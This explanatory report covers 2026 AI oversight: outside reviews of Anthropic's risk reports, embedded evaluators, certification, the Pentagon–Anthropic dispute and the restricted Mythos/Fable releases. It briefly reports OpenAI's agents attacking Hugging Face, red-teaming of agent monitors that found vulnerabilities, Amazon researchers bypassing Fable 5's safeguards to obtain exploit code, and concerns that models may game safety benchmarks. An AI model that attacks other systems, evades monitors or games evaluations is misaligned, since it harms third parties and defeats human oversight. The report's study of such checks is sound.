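The least intrusive outside check is a review of a company's own argument that its models are safe. METR did its first such review in October 2025, of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

Such a review can show whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that people's answers to such surveys are known to be unreliable.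 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own later tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The dispute doesn't change the conclusion about this model, but it matters a lot for deciding how far to trust the next Risk Report, because the company reached the right answer by a method that could as easily have produced a wrong one.

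A reviewer who sees only what the company provides can't tell what is missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. A company's power to veto still casts some doubt on the reviews that are published, because readers see only those the company allowed.

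METR saw extensive private data when it reviewed another part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions of the report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling in the pace of AI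 progress is one sign of a "highly capable" model. Faster research at one company isn't the same as faster progress overall, but someone reading the public version would have thought that threshold was further away.

METR published a companion study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would give the same reason. METR was at least free to report the cuts and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

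Anthropic's managers are not the only people there who can ask for a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's trust of disinterested outsiders could have requested one of the August report but had not, and thought it should do so next time.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some outside scrutiny. They joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

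### Evaluators inside the company

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. The case for embedded evaluators became much stronger in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, often long before release. Others depend more on the company than on the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs.

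In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table shows the access they had obtained by early December.

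| Company | Assessor | What the assessor can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | METR | Internal tools, for a team of six with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| **OpenAI** | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is told first |
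| **OpenAI** | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | The first phase covers only that run |
| **OpenAI** | Transluce | Internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate, over six weeks | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| **OpenAI** | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

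The details of Anthropic's arrangement come partly from *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The details of OpenAI's arrangement come from the assessors and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of an assessment's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment. OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of its foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

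The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because those models are a large part of the reason for having evaluators inside the company. Transluce's findings about them will go to the board committee but not to the public, so they will help only if the committee is willing to overrule managers.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo has already needed that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot.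 Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, had made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because it was voluntary and the assessors were credible, but he concluded that it fell short of what Altman had promised. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

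The length of the visits matters too, because a company that knows an assessor will leave after six weeks can put off whatever it doesn't want seen. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Assessors can still find real faults in short visits. In March 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Later that year, one evaluator from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

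All these assessors depend on the companies for access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. METR's record is mildly reassuring. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than before. But one company's tolerance of one critical review is weak evidence, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. Apollo would prefer developers to state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A company could still ignore a disproved claim, but it would find it harder to act as if there were no problem.

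### A certificate that buyers can read

Few customers will ever read a METR review. A bank choosing a chatbot would rather have a simple mark from a third party, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), written for the Digital Trust Council, argues that independent certification could provide one. It describes the problem as a market for lemons, in which buyers can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

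The paper compares ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, an international management standard and a safety benchmark. Most are good at checking whether an organization has proper procedures. Only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, gives buyers a strong signal, and none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certificates in several tiers. An independent body would assess AI systems in use, and the higher tiers would require evidence of benefit as well as safety. Their most encouraging precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but corporate buyers began to insist on it, which left suppliers little choice. Responsible Care did not have that kind of pressure in its early years.

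One objection to certification is that nobody has the tools to measure trustworthiness. Advocates of certification reply that leading developers already produce most of the evidence, such as test results and incident records, and that certifiers only need to standardize and verify it. Another objection is that this is a job for the law. Advocates reply that legislation is slow and that certification can work in the meantime.

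The second reply is reasonable. The first is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because METR had plenty of Anthropic's evidence and still thought it didn't establish the conclusion. The proposal's lowest tier would also be a poor signal of responsibility if careless companies can assemble the required evidence almost as easily as responsible ones, many of which already have it. Buyers would also learn little from a product's certificate about models that the developer keeps to itself. For example, an excellent AI tutor could earn a high mark for its benefits to pupils while its developer left the weights of a far more dangerous model poorly guarded.

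Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can argue about how to interpret it and eventually agree on standards. Embedded evaluators can't fully substitute for public evidence while companies redact the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions, because other researchers have to accept those conclusions without being able to test them.

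## Limits on military and surveillance use

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on what the US military could do with its models. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to blacklist it. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Courts have since issued two rulings in the dispute, one for each side, and there is an unusually full public record of what each party wanted.

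### Military rules before the dispute

Other developers had already loosened their military rules without a public ultimatum. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when The Intercept noticed that the company had deleted the phrase. OpenAI still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons, but it wanted to allow work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

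Google had made a more prominent promise in 2018. After thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by citing the global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

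The published rules of four other developers are less specific than the two limits that Anthropic defended.

| Company | Military use | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| **Google** | No specific ban since February 2025. Its principles call for human oversight and respect for international law | Its general policy forbids tracking people without their consent |
| **Meta** | The policy for its Llama models bans military use, but since November 2024 Meta has exempted US national-security agencies and their contractors | The same policy bans espionage, with the same exemption |
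| **Microsoft** | No general ban, and it has long sold to armed forces | It restricts persistent tracking of people without consent. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians |
| **xAI** | No general ban, but customers may not develop weapons of mass destruction | It forbids violating people's privacy and has no specific rule for governments |

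Microsoft's decision shows that a broad rule can have consequences, although the company acted only after the Guardian reported what the unit was doing. Meta's exemption shows that a general ban may do little to restrict the customer most likely to want military AI.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules were looser for military customers than for ordinary ones. Military customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of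 Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Under the order, a company such as Google could keep its own surveillance rule in a new contract only if officials made an exception.

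In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, because current models were too unreliable and lacked proper oversight. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic might therefore drop the limit on weapons as models improve, but better models would make the surveillance he described easier.

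The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its stated objection was to letting a supplier decide. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told Amodei that no vendor would hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" or to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation lets the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. He refused on February 26.

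Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, complained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the contractor as the data-analysis company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

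Michael's account of the December meeting, if accurate, is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But a flat ban would not have given the commander even the option of calling for an exception. Anthropic called the Palantir episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that he did not object to that use of Claude.

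On February 27, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### The contract OpenAI signed

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it took the work because the military needed strong models and because it wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It also claimed that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

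The Pentagon accepted different terms from OpenAI than the ones it had just rejected from Anthropic, which largely explains why it made a deal with one company and not the other. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* treats the terms as the same and asks why the Pentagon would suddenly accept them.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal standard** | Lawful uses, except two that the contract named | "All lawful purposes" |
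| **Surveillance of Americans** | A ban on mass surveillance, even where it is legal | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits. An amendment on March 2 ruled out intentional domestic surveillance |
| **Autonomous weapons** | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
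| **Technical controls** | None that let Anthropic enforce its limits | Use only through the cloud, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Since March 2, Pentagon agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) need a separate agreement |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen its terms.

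*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines this question. The extracts that OpenAI has published support its claim better for weapons than for surveillance. They give the date of the weapons directive, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The years attached to the surveillance laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, are only part of their names, and Congress has amended those laws many times. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when someone uses the system. Unless an unpublished clause fixes which versions of the other laws apply, a future Congress could probably widen what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models.

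OpenAI's technical controls are a more convincing advantage. According to Lin, Anthropic's military limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had it. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. OpenAI runs its models itself, so it has some chance of noticing a violation.

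OpenAI also argues that a model confined to the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less clearly so of a system that chooses targets in a data center and sends them to weapons elsewhere. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can test how well the filters work on classified tasks.

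In a February 27 memo to his staff, which later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He apologized for the memo's tone and called it out of date in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He had written it before the March 2 amendment, and as OpenAI's competitor he was not a neutral judge. Judging by the published evidence, Anthropic wanted stricter wording, but OpenAI got better ways to detect a breach.

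### Surveillance that the law allows

Some mass surveillance is legal in the United States, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule it out, but a ban on surveillance would. Amodei noted in his statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, nobody had enough analysts to do much with so many scattered records.

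Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of phone-location data on a million people from a commercial broker. An AI model could combine it with their web browsing records to work out where each person worships, which clinics they visit and whom they met at a protest. If the purchase and the analysis are both legal, a contract for "all lawful purposes" allows the project. Under a contract that includes Anthropic's ban, the same project would put the Pentagon in breach even though nobody had broken a law.

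OpenAI's original wording added little protection against agencies analyzing records they had bought, since it tied the limit on monitoring to laws that allow this. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But an agency might not call its analysis of purchased records surveillance.

The March amendment closed much of this gap. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amendment opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it prohibits only illegal surveillance. That argument looks weak, because the explicit mention of purchased data would then have almost no effect.

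The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap. Anthropic worried that Claude might gather "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An agency searching purchased records for foreign spies could end up with profiles of thousands of Americans without intending to monitor them. A ban on deliberate monitoring might not cover those profiles, and the published extracts don't make clear what the agency would have to do with them.

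OpenAI obtained the amendment within three days of its agreement, while some ChatGPT users were deleting the app in protest. The Pentagon was evidently willing to grant an explicit limit on lawful surveillance to a company that had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. It may have cared more about that rule, or about winning a public dispute, than about keeping the option to analyze purchased data.

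### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to a particular appeals court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out the separate legal basis of each designation.

Lin's case concerned a section of the law on the armed forces (10 U.S.C. § 3252) that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it.

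The Pentagon's own conduct did much to weaken its case. Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, before officials had written the four-page memo justifying it. On March 4, the morning after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model. Lin thought it was odd to treat a suspected saboteur this way. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

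Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government may reject a supplier's terms, as any customer may, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for criticizing it. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) treats this distinction as the center of the ruling.

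The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. Bot Mutiny explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

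Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon couldn't use old versions forever. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the opinion also mentions times when Claude's built-in restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. That episode supports the majority's point that a developer's choices can interfere with official work, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military operation.

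Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

OpenAI may be more exposed to this risk than its contract suggests. The majority's test is whether a supplier can change how a product works so that the military can't use it. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon and can update their filters at any time, so it has more power to deny their use than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement and has no obvious reason to challenge it now. But if a blocked request led to a dispute, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's control over the filters, which is its best safeguard, as evidence against the company.

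Both rulings can stand as a matter of law. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings conflict more directly over why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The majority thought officials excluded the company for refusing a contract term they considered essential, not for its views on AI. The record contains evidence for both explanations. Michael's memo complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press, but the Pentagon had also demanded the disputed term in private for months.

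Legal commentators are also divided. Thayer (2026), who had backed the Pentagon in court, argues for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

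In early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors have no force while Lin's ruling stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

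The administration isn't united on the ban on Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in September that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed it despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### What the refusal prevented

In March 2026, after Anthropic's refusal, news organizations reported that US forces were still using Claude, through Palantir's software, to help identify targets in the war with Iran. Trump's order allowed a phase-out, and Amodei had offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the Pentagon needed to replace them, because he didn't want to deprive troops of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

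Anthropic's two limits allow Claude to help find targets, provided that people decide what to attack. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses he was proud of. Anthropic refused only two military uses, so anyone who admired it for refusing to take part in war had misread the refusal. Anthropic also can't see how the Pentagon uses its models, so it can't confirm that Claude has stayed within the two limits.

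The Pentagon also had other suppliers after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of the ban. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work earlier. A refusal prevents little harm when a rival does the work anyway, so Anthropic may have refused because it objected to doing the work itself, or because it hoped to influence the terms that other companies accepted.

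Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI's terms. OpenAI published red lines on the same two subjects as Anthropic's, and the amendment on purchased data covered the example that Amodei had raised publicly four days earlier. OpenAI might have asked for those terms anyway, but Anthropic's refusal made it much harder for OpenAI to sign an agreement without discussing them.

The Pentagon could sign a new contract more easily than it could do without Anthropic's best models. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA began deploying Mythos in April. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic a national security risk the month before.

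By refusing, Anthropic risked far more than a $200 million agreement. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That was its own estimate, made in a lawsuit, and Lin suspended the measures before most of the loss could occur. Although Amodei may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out two contradictory threats, he had heard both two days before he refused, so he knew that he was risking more than the contract.

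## Models and products delayed, restricted or withdrawn

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved a contract with a published value. Outsiders have less information when a company delays or withdraws a model, because they rarely know what the company would otherwise have sold, or when. Such decisions became common in 2026. Developers kept models from the public, interrupted training and in one case switched off two models worldwide, usually citing safety or security.

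### Five questions

Five questions help to show how much a decision of this kind reveals about a company.

1. What reason did the company give? A specific reason has consequences that outsiders can look for. A company that holds a model back because its filters are weak should release it once the filters improve.
2. Who bore the cost? A sacrifice is evidence of principle only if it would have cost an unprincipled company more. A delay that mostly hurts customers, or frees chips that the company needs elsewhere, is weak evidence.
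3. Did rivals already sell the same thing? If they did, withdrawing a product loses customers and prevents little harm. If they didn't, withholding it may prevent a lot of harm, and disappointed customers have nowhere else to go.
4. Did the company reverse the decision? A reversal fits the stated reason if the company had dealt with the problem by then. It looks suspicious if only demand had changed.
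5. Did a government compel it? If so, the decision says almost nothing about the company's motives, though the way it complied may.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. It was the company's best model for writing software, and the same skill made it good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reported that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

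Anthropic offered the model only to organizations that could use it to repair such flaws before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. By June about 200 organizations had access, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

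On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had much stronger safeguards. If a user asked for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model usually answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and remained available only to vetted partners. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

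Skeptics have offered two other explanations for the restriction. One is marketing, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, is sympathetic to people who see Anthropic's warnings this way, but accepts that Mythos may really be better at exploiting security flaws and that a cautious release was justified.

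The other explanation is a shortage of computing power. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that some people wondered whether Anthropic couldn't have handled the demand. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

Some evidence suggests a chip shortage. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its standard subscriptions after two weeks and bring it back once supply caught up with demand. If chips were short in June, they were probably short in April too. A company short of chips gives up little by withholding a model, and it might ration the model much as Anthropic did, with a high price and a short list of customers.

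However, a chip shortage doesn't explain what Anthropic did after June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they presumably cost about the same to run, and a shortage would have been a reason to restrict both. Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The updates in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the company also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organizations.

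Marketing is harder to rule out, because the restricted program brought Anthropic publicity and put its best model in front of some of the world's largest software buyers. The credits also cost it less than $100 million if its prices were above the cost of running the model. But a company that wanted only attention would have had little reason to make the public version more annoying to use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests.

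On balance, the stated reason fits Anthropic's actions better than either alternative. It is much less clear how much the restriction cost the company. Anthropic considered Mythos better at these tasks than any other model, so the customers it turned away couldn't have bought an equivalent from a competitor, and Anthropic probably postponed more sales than it lost.

Another restriction on Fable 5 deserves less credit. Anthropic initially made the model less useful to people building advanced language models, without telling them when it was doing so. It disclosed the practice in its technical documentation and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. But those developers are also its competitors, so the restriction mainly hurt them and helped protect Anthropic's lead.

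After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It still limited competitors, but it began to pass such requests to the older model openly instead of secretly.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and that the change had "real costs" with customers. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on the data because it is so valuable, though Anthropic has said it won't. If it does, the safety reason for collecting the data will look much weaker.

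### The export-control shutdown

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to take both new models away from everyone.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| June 18 | Members of Congress ask the department to explain its legal authority |
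| June 23 | A customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organizations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including some of its own much older and smaller ones, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in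 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

 

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)) meant to keep technology from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

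Lawyers doubted that either covered the case. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from any country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

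The department's best reply might be that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though experts can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

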